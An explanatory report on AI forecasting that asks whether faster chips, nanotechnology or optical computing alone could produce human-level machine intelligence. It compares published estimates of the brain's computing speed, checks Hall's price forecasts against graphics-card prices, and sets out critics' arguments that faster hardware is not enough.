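# Could Better Chips, Nanotechnology or Optical Computing Lead to Human-Level Machine Intelligence?

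## What the question means and the terms it uses

Whether better computer hardware could bring machines to human-level intelligence is an old dispute in artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting. By 2006, computers had been getting faster and cheaper for about forty years. Some forecasters extended this trend to the point where computers would reach their estimates of the human brain's speed, and expected machines to match human thought at about that time. Critics replied that a computer as fast as a brain would still need a program, and that nobody knew which program to run.

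Fellows of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence heard both views at a meeting in July 2006. According to the notes in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (Chao and Aggarwal, 2006), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that we can be confident machines will pass for human in conversation within 25 years, citing exponential trends in supercomputer power, transistor prices and brain scanning. They also record that the next day John McCarthy, who named the field, listed "Kurzweil's blunder" under the question of when human-level AI would arrive. McCarthy had stated his objection four years earlier in *Ray Kurzweil* (2002), a pair of replies by Sawyer and McCarthy. He argued that human-level AI will come but needs fundamental conceptual advances, so it might take five years or five hundred.

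The two sides agreed on more than this suggests. The nanotechnology writer J. Storrs Hall extended the price curve of computing and concluded that a million dollars already bought enough processing power for a cleverly designed AI. Hall (2006) wrote in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, "We only need to know how to program it." McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Both said the program was missing, but Hall treated it as the last of several requirements, while McCarthy treated it as the only one.

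### What counts as human-level

Human-level machine intelligence here means a machine's ability to do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, at least as well as they do it. The definition concerns results and leaves open whether the machine works like a brain, whether it has experiences, and how much electricity it uses. McCarthy set a similar aim for the field, which was to make programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do.

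Other writers set different thresholds or use different terms. Kurzweil's forecast used the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a questioner, through typed conversation, that it is a person. McCarthy called this test one-sided because a machine that passes should certainly count as intelligent, but an intelligent machine might fail because it knows too little about people to imitate one. Kurzweil also used "strong AI" for systems that match or exceed human intelligence. In a reply to Kurzweil summarized by Proulx (2007), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel preferred "artificial general intelligence", partly because the human level is hard to define. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines "superintelligence" as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

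Children gain abilities in a roughly fixed order but machines don't, so the word "level" is also a little misleading. McCarthy observed that programs might have abilities that children develop only as teenagers and still lack some that two-year-olds have. A machine can therefore be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and two observers with different definitions of human-level intelligence can disagree about whether the same machine fulfills the forecast.

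### Three claims about hardware

"Better hardware will give us human-level AI" can mean at least three things, and much of the argument comes from sliding between them.

- Claim (a): faster hardware is sufficient. Run the methods already known on fast enough machines, and human-level intelligence results.
- Claim (b): hardware is the main obstacle. The known methods may fall short, but once computation is cheap, researchers will find the missing ones without great delay.
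- Claim (c): hardware is one necessary input among several. Progress also needs better methods, and perhaps data and money, and cheap computation does not bring these along by itself.

Claim (a) needs a date, because any method counts as known once someone has found it. In the 2006 dispute, it refers to the methods known in 2006. Few named people seem to have held the claim in this pure form, and critics described it more often than anyone defended it. In *One Half a Manifesto* (Edge, 2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier attributed to some colleagues the hope that a learning program would grow huge and fast enough to have a moment of insight and rewrite its own operating system. Kurzweil, the critics' usual target, rejected (a) outright. In his reply to Lanier, *One Half an Argument* (Edge), he agreed that enough hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition".

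A test of (a) gives an old method more computation and changes nothing else. If the method's ability keeps rising across many kinds of work, that supports the claim, and if it levels off well short of people, that counts against it. Chess offers narrow support. Chess programs play well mainly by brute force, and McCarthy put the computation needed to beat a world champion this way at about 200 million positions a second. McCarthy drew the opposite lesson, though, that when a computer needs enormous calculation to do what a person does with little, its designers have not understood the task. That may well be true, but the definition above covers any machine that can do the work, however wastefully.

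Claim (b) had more defenders. Bostrom wrote that the AI projects of the 1970s could not have succeeded because their hardware was not powerful enough, and that this cause of failure would soon disappear. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, held much the same view and added that AI researchers had not benefited from cheaper computers. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec says the field's machines cost $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s and a few thousand dollars by the 1990s. Budgets fell about as fast as computing power per dollar rose, so researchers' machines barely gained power for decades. In a discussion of this work, Moravec (1998) mainly blamed a lack of money, and to a lesser extent McCarthy and others, who had taught generations of students that greater power was unnecessary.

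Evidence would support (b) if it showed that ability stays flat while researchers' machines get no more powerful, then rises soon after they get better ones, with new methods appearing because the better machines make them practical to try. Old ideas that start to work on new machines would support it too. Humphrys, in *"Not Enough Stuff" arguments in AI*, says this has happened throughout the field's history. A long stretch in which researchers have ample computation and make little headway would count against (b). So would a new method that turns out to run well on old machines, since the hardware for it was already there. The weak spot of (b) is the phrase "without great delay", because no amount of waiting can refute the claim unless its defender names a period.

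In Moravec's history, hardware stayed flat and progress was slow for decades, as (b) predicts. A shortage of ideas would have produced the same slow progress, so it is hard to tell whether hardware was the cause.

Almost everyone accepts the weakest form of claim (c). Bostrom says plainly that superintelligence requires software as well as hardware, and so does Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, in an argument that AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises. Claims (b) and (c) differ on where the software comes from. Kurzweil expected it to come from studying the brain, which better scanners and computers would speed up, so the methods would arrive on roughly the same schedule as the hardware. Allen thought a detailed scientific understanding of the brain was unlikely even by 2045, so on his view progress in methods does not follow the hardware's schedule.

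Evidence for (c) has to separate the effect of better chips from the effects of larger budgets and better methods. It might come from cases where hardware grew more powerful and ability did not improve, from cases where ability improved on unchanged hardware, or from measurements of how much each input contributed to a gain. (c) would be false if old methods on faster hardware turned out to be enough, in which case (a) would be right. It would also be false if someone wrote a human-level program for a 1970s computer. McCarthy would then be right, and hardware would be necessary only in the sense that a program needs some computer to run on.

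### What "incremental" means

An incremental improvement makes an existing thing faster, smaller, cheaper or larger without changing the principle it works on. McCarthy (2004) answered "No" when asked whether more of the same would produce human-level AI. His examples were another factor of 1,000 in computer speed, more facts of the same kind in a hand-built knowledge base, and bigger neural networks. Incremental improvements can add up to a large change, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024.

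A new kind of program, by contrast, does something that the old one could not do at any speed. Many programs finish sooner on faster hardware but produce no better results. Kassan, in *A.I. Gone Awry* (2006), pointed out that a personal computer should be about a hundred thousand times more powerful than one of 25 years earlier, but that a word processor is not a hundred thousand times better. Other programs can use extra computation to produce better answers. A chess program can find better moves by examining more positions, and a learning program can study more examples. Most of the case for incremental hardware rests on such programs. They also make it harder to separate incremental progress from a new kind of program, because a learning program given a thousand times more to study may acquire abilities that nobody wrote into it. This report counts the learning procedure and the system's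 design as the method, and whatever the system learns as the product. Using a known procedure on a larger scale is therefore incremental, however surprising the result.

### Chips and how to measure them

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch that another electrical signal turns on or off. A few transistors wired together can compare or add two binary digits, and enough of them can carry out any calculation. A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds transistors, now often billions of them, and their wiring. A clock signal keeps the transistors in step, and the clock speed is the number of times it ticks per second. Three gigahertz is three billion ticks per second. A higher clock speed makes each step quicker. With more transistors, a chip can also do more at each step if the work can be split into parts that run at the same time.

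AI programs mostly multiply and add numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. Compute is the amount of calculation used to build or run an AI system. The forecasts from 2006 often used teraops (trillions of operations per second) instead, and did not always specify the type of operation.

Precision is the number of bits, or binary digits, used to store each number. Eight bits can represent 256 different values, and sixteen bits can represent 65,536. Shorter numbers need fewer transistors to multiply and less wiring to move, so a chip can process more of them per second, but the rounding errors are larger. A speed in FLOP/s therefore means little unless the precision is also given.

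Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on an affordable chip doubles about every two years, but people have also used the name for several other trends. Bostrom stated it as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months, then noted that Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, had spoken in 1965 of circuit density doubling every year and in 1975 of it doubling every two years. The difference between these definitions hardly mattered while smaller transistors also ran faster without using more power per unit of chip area, a rule called Dennard scaling, but it matters now. Bostrom proposed using the name for computing power per dollar. This report calls that quantity price-performance and uses "Moore's law" only for the number of transistors.

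The hopeful view includes three hardware routes to human-level machine intelligence. Better chips have more and smaller transistors, arranged to suit the arithmetic of AI. Nanotechnology builds devices from parts measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre, and its most ambitious form would place individual atoms. Hall noted that ordinary chips with features under 100 nanometres already qualified as nanotechnology under the definition used by the US government's research programme. Optical computing uses light instead of electric current to carry data or do part of the calculation.

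### Neural networks, training and running

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The name comes from the units' loose likeness to nerve cells. According to Kassan, a typical network in 2006 had at most 64 input units and about as many in the middle. A network with three layers of 64 units, and every unit joined to every unit in the next layer, has 2 × 64 × 64 = 8,192 weights.

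Nobody sets these weights by hand. In training, the computer shows the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and measures the error. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for each weight, how much a slight change would raise or lower that error. The computer moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in weight)

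Then it takes the next example, and repeats this many times. The method was well known long before 2006. Bostrom judged in 1998 that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand units but scaled badly, because training time rose steeply with size. If that judgement was wrong, or if faster machines could handle the longer training, then much of what seemed to require a new idea actually required more computing power.

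Running a network means using the finished weights to answer a new input. In the small example, this takes one multiplication and about one addition per weight, or some 16,000 operations. Training on one example takes roughly three times as many, since the computer must also work out the corrections. Training on a million examples therefore takes about 49 billion operations, as many as running the network three million times. The developer has to train the network only once, but every use requires running it again. As Bostrom noted, another machine can copy the finished weights and immediately perform equally well without being trained.

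Hardware matters both for training a system and for running it. Training takes a total number of operations, which a slow machine can reach by working for longer. Running the trained system takes enough operations per second to answer as fast as its users need. Comparing a computer's speed with a brain's helps estimate the hardware needed to run a human-level system that has already been trained, but it is much less useful for estimating what it takes to produce one. A machine that ran at exactly the speed of a brain and learned no more efficiently than a child would need at least as many years as a child to learn the same things.

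## Forecasts that compared computer speed with the brain

A forecast of the price of computing at the brain's speed needs an estimate of that speed. For forecasters between 1998 and 2006, this estimate was harder to make than the price projection. They either scaled up from a small part of the brain that computers could already imitate or counted the signals that pass between nerve cells.

### Scaling up from the retina

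Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each carries a signal about edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A vision program of the time needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

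1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina and multiplied. The answer is 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 teraops, which Moravec expected home computers to reach before 2030.

The factor of 100,000 is less certain than it looks. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full square centimetre, the 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain would be only 30,000 times as large. In a comment printed with Moravec's paper, Anders Sandberg preferred to compare numbers of neurons (nerve cells). The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which would lower the answer to between 10^12 and 10^13. Sandberg wrote that this comparison showed Moravec's figure was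 too small, but it implies that the figure was too large. Sandberg also counted the signals between small columns of cells in the brain's outer layer and got 10^16. Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of cells because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one. He also argued that the end result of the signalling matters rather than the amount.

Moravec also checked the estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply that fraction of his brain's power to chess, but nobody had measured it. If Deep Blue had needed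 ten times the speed to win, a third might have sounded plausible too, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

### Counting signals

Bostrom used Moravec's number as a lower bound and found an upper bound by counting signals at synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17,

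which Bostrom rounded to 10^17 operations per second. With computer speed doubling every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for machines of the same speed. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, allowed two years per doubling and still expected a supercomputer to reach the upper figure before 2019.

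Kurzweil's numbers lie between these bounds. In *The Singularity*, a talk from about 2001, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, or 200 per second for each of its hundred trillion connections. Kurzweil (2006) gave 10^16 and called this "a little more conservative" than Moravec's estimate. Kurzweil later said that his calculation for the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* had given about 10^14, and that he had extended the range to 10^16 to be safe. *Brain limits*, an essay on the website of the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, also arrives at 10^16, but it assumes ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil and a twentieth of the activity at each, so the matching totals are weak evidence for the figure.

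### Why the estimates differ by factors of thousands

The forecasters disagreed mainly about how much of the brain's detail a computer has to copy. Dividing each total by the brain's 10^11 neurons shows this most clearly.

| Estimate | What the computer copies | Operations per second for each neuron | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | The joint effect of groups of about 1,000 neurons | 1,000 | 10^14 |
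| Kurzweil | Activity at each connection | 100,000 | 10^16 |
| Bostrom, upper bound | Every signal at every synapse | 1 million | 10^17 |
| Blue Brain, scaled up | The electrical channels inside each neuron | About 2 billion | 2 × 10^19 or more |

Moravec conceded that 1,000 instructions per second is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses in that time. The figure assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what a whole group of neurons achieves. By contrast, Blue Brain, a project that a Swiss institute and IBM launched in 2005, planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in fine biological detail on a machine running at 22.8 teraFLOP/s. Bostrom scaled this up to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s for the whole brain, although using the 10^11 neurons in the original paper would give a figure ten times higher.

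AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates that vary even more widely, from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. For emulating a human brain, which is a stricter aim than human-level intelligence, it cites Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

Nobody knew which details of the brain mattered. Bostrom guessed that simple standard parts could stand in for neurons, but he also saw a problem with the low estimate. Engineers can replace a thousand neurons with a short program only if they know what those neurons do, and they might not find out until they had a working model of the whole brain. The low estimate therefore requires less hardware but more understanding. Because the amount of hardware needed depends on how good the software is, a forecaster can't settle the hardware requirement first and leave the software for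 later.

The most careful review came in 2020. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do, which suggested 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s;
- scaling up from a part that computers can already imitate, as Moravec did;
- using the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling;
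- using the rate at which the brain moves information around, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly.

The energy method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, and the brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Converting erased bits to FLOPs requires further assumptions, and Carlsmith didn't consider the argument conclusive.

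Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's figure, is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is required below 10%. Carlsmith gave Moravec's method less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain, and noted that some newer neural-network models of retinal cells imply higher figures. All these figures describe a speed that would probably be enough, but a machine that solved the same problems differently might need far less.

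### Hall's price table

In March 2006, J. Storrs Hall's *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* combined these estimates with a price forecast. Hall took Kurzweil's 10,000 teraops as the top of the range and 10 teraops as the bottom, reasoning that estimates such as Moravec's were a hundred to a thousand times lower. (Moravec's own figure is a hundred times lower.) Hall considered the two ends compatible because the low figure was for "sophisticated algorithmic AI", which reproduces mental functions with purpose-built programs, and the high one was for a brute-force simulation of the brain.

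Hall then listed how much computing power $1,000 would buy: 0.001 teraops in 2000, 1 in 2010, 1,000 in 2020 and 1,000,000 in 2030, which amounts to doubling every year. At that rate, $1,000 would buy 10 teraops in about 2013 and 10,000 in about 2023, so Hall expected the algorithmic kind of AI to become viable in the 2010s and the brute-force kind in the 2020s. Hall also reasoned that a company would pay a million dollars for a good decision-maker. That sum would have bought about 60 teraops in 2006, so Hall concluded that the hardware for algorithmic AI was already affordable.

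Hall expected progress towards atomically precise nanotechnology to keep the curve on track through 2030. No one had yet written a program that could learn and extend itself. Hall thought the necessary breakthroughs could easily come within a decade, but admitted that breakthroughs are hard to predict.

Graphics cards are a fair test of the price forecast. Their chips were designed to draw images, which takes many simple calculations at once, and AI researchers adopted the cards because neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic. The table below shows the peak speeds that Nvidia, the leading maker, published for three of its cards, divided by their launch prices.

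| Year | Hall's curve, teraops per $1,000 | Card and launch price | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 | GeForce GTX 480, $499 | 2.7 | no faster mode | no faster mode |
| 2020 | 1,000 | GeForce RTX 3080, $699 | 43 | 340 | 680 |
| 2025 | about 32,000 | GeForce RTX 5080, $999 | 56 | 450 | 900 |

Hall's forecast for 2010 was, if anything, too cautious. Whether his forecast for 2020 was met depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The card fell short by a factor of 23 at 32 bits, by a factor of three at 8 bits, and by a third at 4 bits. Nvidia also advertised twice the speed for calculations in which half the weights are zero, and at that speed the card just passes 1,000 teraops per $1,000 at 4 bits. By 2025 the forecast was too high at every precision. The newer card is behind Hall's curve by a factor of about 560 at 32 bits and 35 at 4 bits, and adjusting for inflation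 since 2006 would close little of the gap. These figures also overstate the computing speed a buyer gets per dollar, since they leave out the price of the rest of the computer and few programs reach a chip's peak speed. The specialised chips in data centres cost more for the same arithmetic. Carlsmith's 2020 example, at about 10^14 FLOP/s for $10,000, provides only 10 teraops per $1,000.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) compares chips at 32-bit precision, but notes that modern AI training typically uses shorter numbers and runs faster. The shorter numbers seem fairer for comparing chips with a brain, because Bostrom's calculation counts one operation for each bit of a five-bit signal and so doesn't require 32-bit arithmetic. However, part of the gain at low precision comes from accepting less accurate results, and numbers can't be shortened indefinitely.

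Kurzweil's own data also suggest that Hall's curve was too steep. In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, he calculated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. Annual doubling over those roughly 18 years would have given about 260,000 times as much. In an interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil put the latest value at 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 135 teraops per $1,000, without specifying their precision. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, even his 2005 book predicted that $1,000 would buy only 10^17 computations per second in the early 2030s, a tenth of what Hall expected by 2030.

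The forecast error matters less to Hall's conclusion than its size suggests. A million dollars' worth of the 2020 cards had a combined peak of about 43,000 teraops at 32 bits, four times the top of Hall's range. At Hall's price, a company could already have bought enough processing power to match the brain, even by the highest estimate Hall used.

Moravec also estimated the brain's memory, assigning one byte to each of its hundred trillion synapses for a total of 100 terabytes. He observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. Graphics cards have far less memory for their speed. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, so matching Moravec's figure would take more than 6,000 of them. Carlsmith cautioned that FLOP/s is often not the limit in brain modelling, and described a simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that lacked the memory to store its synapses and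 had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

### A lifetime of computation

None of these speeds covers training. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition network that needed about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A rough equivalent for people is the computation a brain performs while its owner grows up and acquires a profession. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so at Carlsmith's central figure

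10^15 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the computation in such a lifetime. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in 2023 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, or about 20 and 500 lifetimes. Most leading developers no longer publish the figure. The comparison is as uncertain as the brain estimates. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s puts a lifetime between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Grok 4 is above that range.

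GPT-3 wrote fluent prose after training that used roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, but it couldn't do most of the work of an adult with thirty years' experience. One explanation is that people learn more from each operation than the networks of 2020 did. Another is that evolution has already shaped the brain before a person starts learning. It is unclear how much this head start helps. Moravec pointed out that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the brain's connections one by one, and Bostrom cited evidence that much of the brain's outer layer can take over new functions after an early injury. If they were right, people inherit only a small amount of information, but that could still be enough to describe a very good learning method.

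### Brain-speed computers without human-level ability

These forecasts give a date for fast enough hardware. To turn that into a date for human-level machine intelligence, the forecaster must also assume that the intelligence will follow soon after, an assumption that can be checked. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 teraops, well past Moravec's figure, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In a 2008 postscript, he again found no major breakthrough and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which Carlsmith lists at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and a billion dollars, had passed Bostrom's upper bound as well, but no machine at the time could do most human intellectual work.

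This counts against claim (a), that known methods would reach human level on fast enough machines, but how much depends on whether anyone tried. Supercomputers mostly ran physical and biological simulations, and nobody spent years running a general learning program on Blue Gene/L. The lifetime figure also shows that raw speed was a poor milestone. Even at Moravec's low estimate for the brain, Blue Gene/L would have needed more than 11 years at its record speed to perform thirty years' worth of a brain's computation. At Carlsmith's estimate, which is ten times higher, Fugaku could have done it in about four weeks. If total computation is what matters, the hardware arrived around 2020, and the absence of human-level machines in the years after 2005 is weaker evidence against (a) than it seems. GPT-3's limits are more direct evidence against (a), because its computation went into learning.

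Moravec didn't hold claim (a). When the economist Robin Hanson pressed him, Moravec agreed that if a few researchers were given 100 teraops overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". In Moravec's example, a field of 1,000 researchers on ordinary workstations would get brain-level hardware in year 20. If the field kept only ten researchers and spent the savings on supercomputers, the hardware would arrive in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Moravec considered computer power "the pacing factor" only for a large field whose machines improved gradually, which is claim (b), that hardware is the main obstacle.

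### Insight or luck

On that reading, Moravec's forecast did well. He expected cheap brain-level hardware in the 2020s and spoke of working towards "AI around 2020". In January 2025 Nvidia began selling a $1,999 graphics card for home computers with a peak speed of about 105 teraFLOP/s at 32-bit precision, which meets the 100-teraops forecast five years early. Systems that could converse, write programs and answer questions in most academic subjects appeared in the early 2020s. McCarthy gave no date to compare with these developments.

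Some of these forecasts were perceptive. Moravec noticed that programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors when computers ran at 10 MIPS and began to learn from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS. He expected learning to matter more as computing power grew. He also expected big computers "at the factory" to process large training sets and then distribute the results to many smaller machines, and developers now do much the same. Kurzweil similarly writes in his 2024 book that researchers largely ignored neural networks until cheaper hardware made them practical in the mid-2010s.

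The date itself depended a good deal on luck. Carlsmith's range covers a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Someone who started from the other end of the range would have been off by about 13 years at one doubling a year, or by more than 26 years at one doubling every two years.

Moravec also underestimated how much people would spend on AI. In 1998 he argued that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available, so AI would have to wait for $1,000 hardware. A reader, David Villa, suggested spending the money anyway, if only to prove that it could work. Moravec answered that it would take at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few people saw the need. In the 2020s companies did spend sums like that on training single models. They had to, because even at its peak 8-bit speed, one RTX 5080 would need about 1,400 years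 to repeat GPT-4's training. Moravec had also underestimated how much computation learning would take, so his two errors partly cancelled.

Hanson also objected to Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware, which were chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computer speed was the limit there. They worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and Moravec had given no reason to expect progress on those to keep pace with hardware. Large language models did eventually acquire much of that knowledge, by using computation to learn from enormous collections of text, but Moravec hadn't foreseen that route. In his 1998 paper, he pinned his hopes on a commercial robot industry, with lizard-like machines by 2010. He also placed social interaction beside hand-eye coordination among the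 last human abilities that computers would match, but fluent conversation came well before robots with capable hands.

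## Arguments that faster hardware alone is not enough

Well before any computer reached the estimated speed of a brain, critics doubted that faster hardware alone would lead to human-level intelligence. Five of their arguments still come up, though one is hardly about machines' ability. Several concern running the same program faster, and these are much weaker when a faster machine runs a larger program or trains it for longer.

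### A faster computer computes nothing new

With enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that another can, because it can imitate the other machine step by step. A faster computer therefore produces the same answer sooner. A program that fails to think on a slow computer will also fail on a fast one, so whatever AI is missing must be in the program. The same argument applies to exotic hardware because, as McCarthy noted in *Basic Questions*, computers can simulate any kind of machine. He added that inventors who hoped a new sort of machine would have a new sort of intelligence usually simulated it on a computer and came to doubt that it was worth building.

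A slower computer can do the same work as a faster one with enough time, but the time needed may be impractical. In 1996 the theorem-proving program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. According to Moravec, the run took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. A 1-MIPS computer, the usual kind in AI laboratories until 1990, could have found the same proof in just under five years if it had enough memory. Few researchers would tie up a computer for that long on a run that might well fail.

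The gap is far wider for learning, and a slow computer could learn what GPT-4 learned only in theory. At a million operations per second, training GPT-4 would take some 600 billion years, more than 40 times the age of the universe, and a machine of that speed would typically have had about a megabyte of memory.

Hardware speed also determines which programs are useful and which ideas researchers can test. Robot vision programs of the 1990s needed an hour or so at 10 MIPS to find objects in a cluttered bin. At 10,000 MIPS, they would take about four seconds, fast enough for a robot to act on the results. Moravec had no data on more ambitious vision programs, because "research careers are too short" to wait for the results.

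Because computers are universal, a faster one cannot compute anything that a slower one couldn't in principle. Universality does not determine how much speed a program needs to match a person. McCarthy's view that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough also depends on there being a very efficient program for human-level intelligence, and nobody has found one.

### A dog's mind at high speed

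Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, asked readers of his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and consider whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Presumably it would not. A dog can't follow a proof because of how its mind is built, and running that mind faster only produces the same kinds of thoughts more quickly. Likewise, if today's programs lack some kind of thought that people have, faster hardware won't supply it.

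Vinge distinguished a mind that is merely faster than ours from one that is smarter, and he expected the smarter kind. Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* quotes his essay's opening forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He was not arguing against hardware, since he based that date largely on the steady improvement of computers.

In *Merging man and machine*, a MercatorNet review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, the Fordham University computer scientist Bob Moniot argued that AI needed "a qualitative, not merely a quantitative leap". He accused Kurzweil of repeating the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 mistake of assuming that existing systems only needed scaling up a bit.

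The dog example assumes that faster hardware would only run the same mind faster, but the extra speed can be used in other ways. A computer that is 1,000 times faster can run a neural network 1,000 times as large at the old pace, if it has enough memory. It can also train a network of the old size on 1,000 times as many examples in the same period, or split the gain between size and examples. The resulting network has different weights, so it may give answers that the old one would never have reached at any speed. Experiments are needed to tell whether those answers amount to a new kind of thought, but the results with language models, whose errors fall predictably as they grow, mostly count against the dog argument.

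Moniot doubted that anyone could adapt neural networks to tasks as sophisticated as understanding language. That was wrong, since large language models are neural networks and wrote fluent prose by 2020. But their developers used new network designs as well as more computation, so Moniot may have been right that something new was required.

Brain size in animals is weak evidence that more hardware alone would produce more intelligence. People have much larger brains than dogs, but elephants have larger brains than people. In *New report*, an announcement of his paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that our ancestors' brains grew as extra brain tissue became more useful, presumably because the wiring had improved. If so, we can't use the fossil record to measure how much intelligence size alone adds.

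In chess, more speed once looked like a different kind of thought. Deep Blue was a scaled-up version of Deep Thought, a machine that students at Carnegie Mellon University had built ten years earlier. As Moravec tells it, Kasparov found all other chess computers mechanically predictable but saw an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue, and at times worried that people were feeding it ideas. Deep Blue's builders attributed its success to a database of openings and endings, carefully tuned scoring and raw speed. The impression of a shaken opponent is weak evidence about the machine, but it suggests that even an expert can't always tell whether a computer is thinking more deeply or only searching further ahead.

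### Search that outgrows the computer

Many hard problems require searching through combinations. If a problem involves n yes-or-no choices, there are 2^n combinations, and each further choice doubles the work. Since 2^10 is 1,024, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. A machine that checks a billion combinations per second checks about 2^46 in a day. To handle 100 choices in a day, it would have to be about 2^54 times faster. If speed doubled every two years, that would take more than a century.

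Chess grows even faster. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking d half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) means examining 35^d positions. A 1,000-fold speed-up adds

log(1,000) / log(35) ≈ 1.9 half-moves.

The conclusion is that brute force fails on problems of any real size, so human-level intelligence must rely on something else.

Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions per second and looked an average of 14 half-moves ahead. With about 35 legal moves per position, a full search to that depth would cover about 4 × 10^21 positions and take about 650,000 years at that speed. Chess programs avoid nearly all of this work by pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level. If the opponent could answer another move by winning the program's queen for nothing, the program can reject that move without examining the other 34 replies. If the program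 always examines the strongest moves first, pruning cuts the work to about 2 × 35^7 positions, or 11 minutes at Deep Blue's speed, without changing the move it chooses.

The table shows what a better method and a 1,000-fold faster machine each contribute. 3-SAT is a logic problem explained below. Its row uses the best running time known before October 2026, ignoring smaller factors.

| Search | Speed and time allowed | Reachable size | With 1,000 times the speed |
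|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination, 2^n | A billion steps per second for a day | n ≈ 46 | n ≈ 56 |
| 3-SAT in about 1.307^n steps | A billion steps per second for a day | n ≈ 120 | n ≈ 146 |
| Chess, every move | 200 million positions per second for 3 minutes | 7 half-moves | 9 half-moves |
| Chess, ideal pruning | 200 million positions per second for 3 minutes | 13 half-moves | 17 half-moves |

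For the logic problem, the better method raises the largest solvable size from 46 to 120. A computer that checks every combination would have to be about 10^22 times faster to reach 120.

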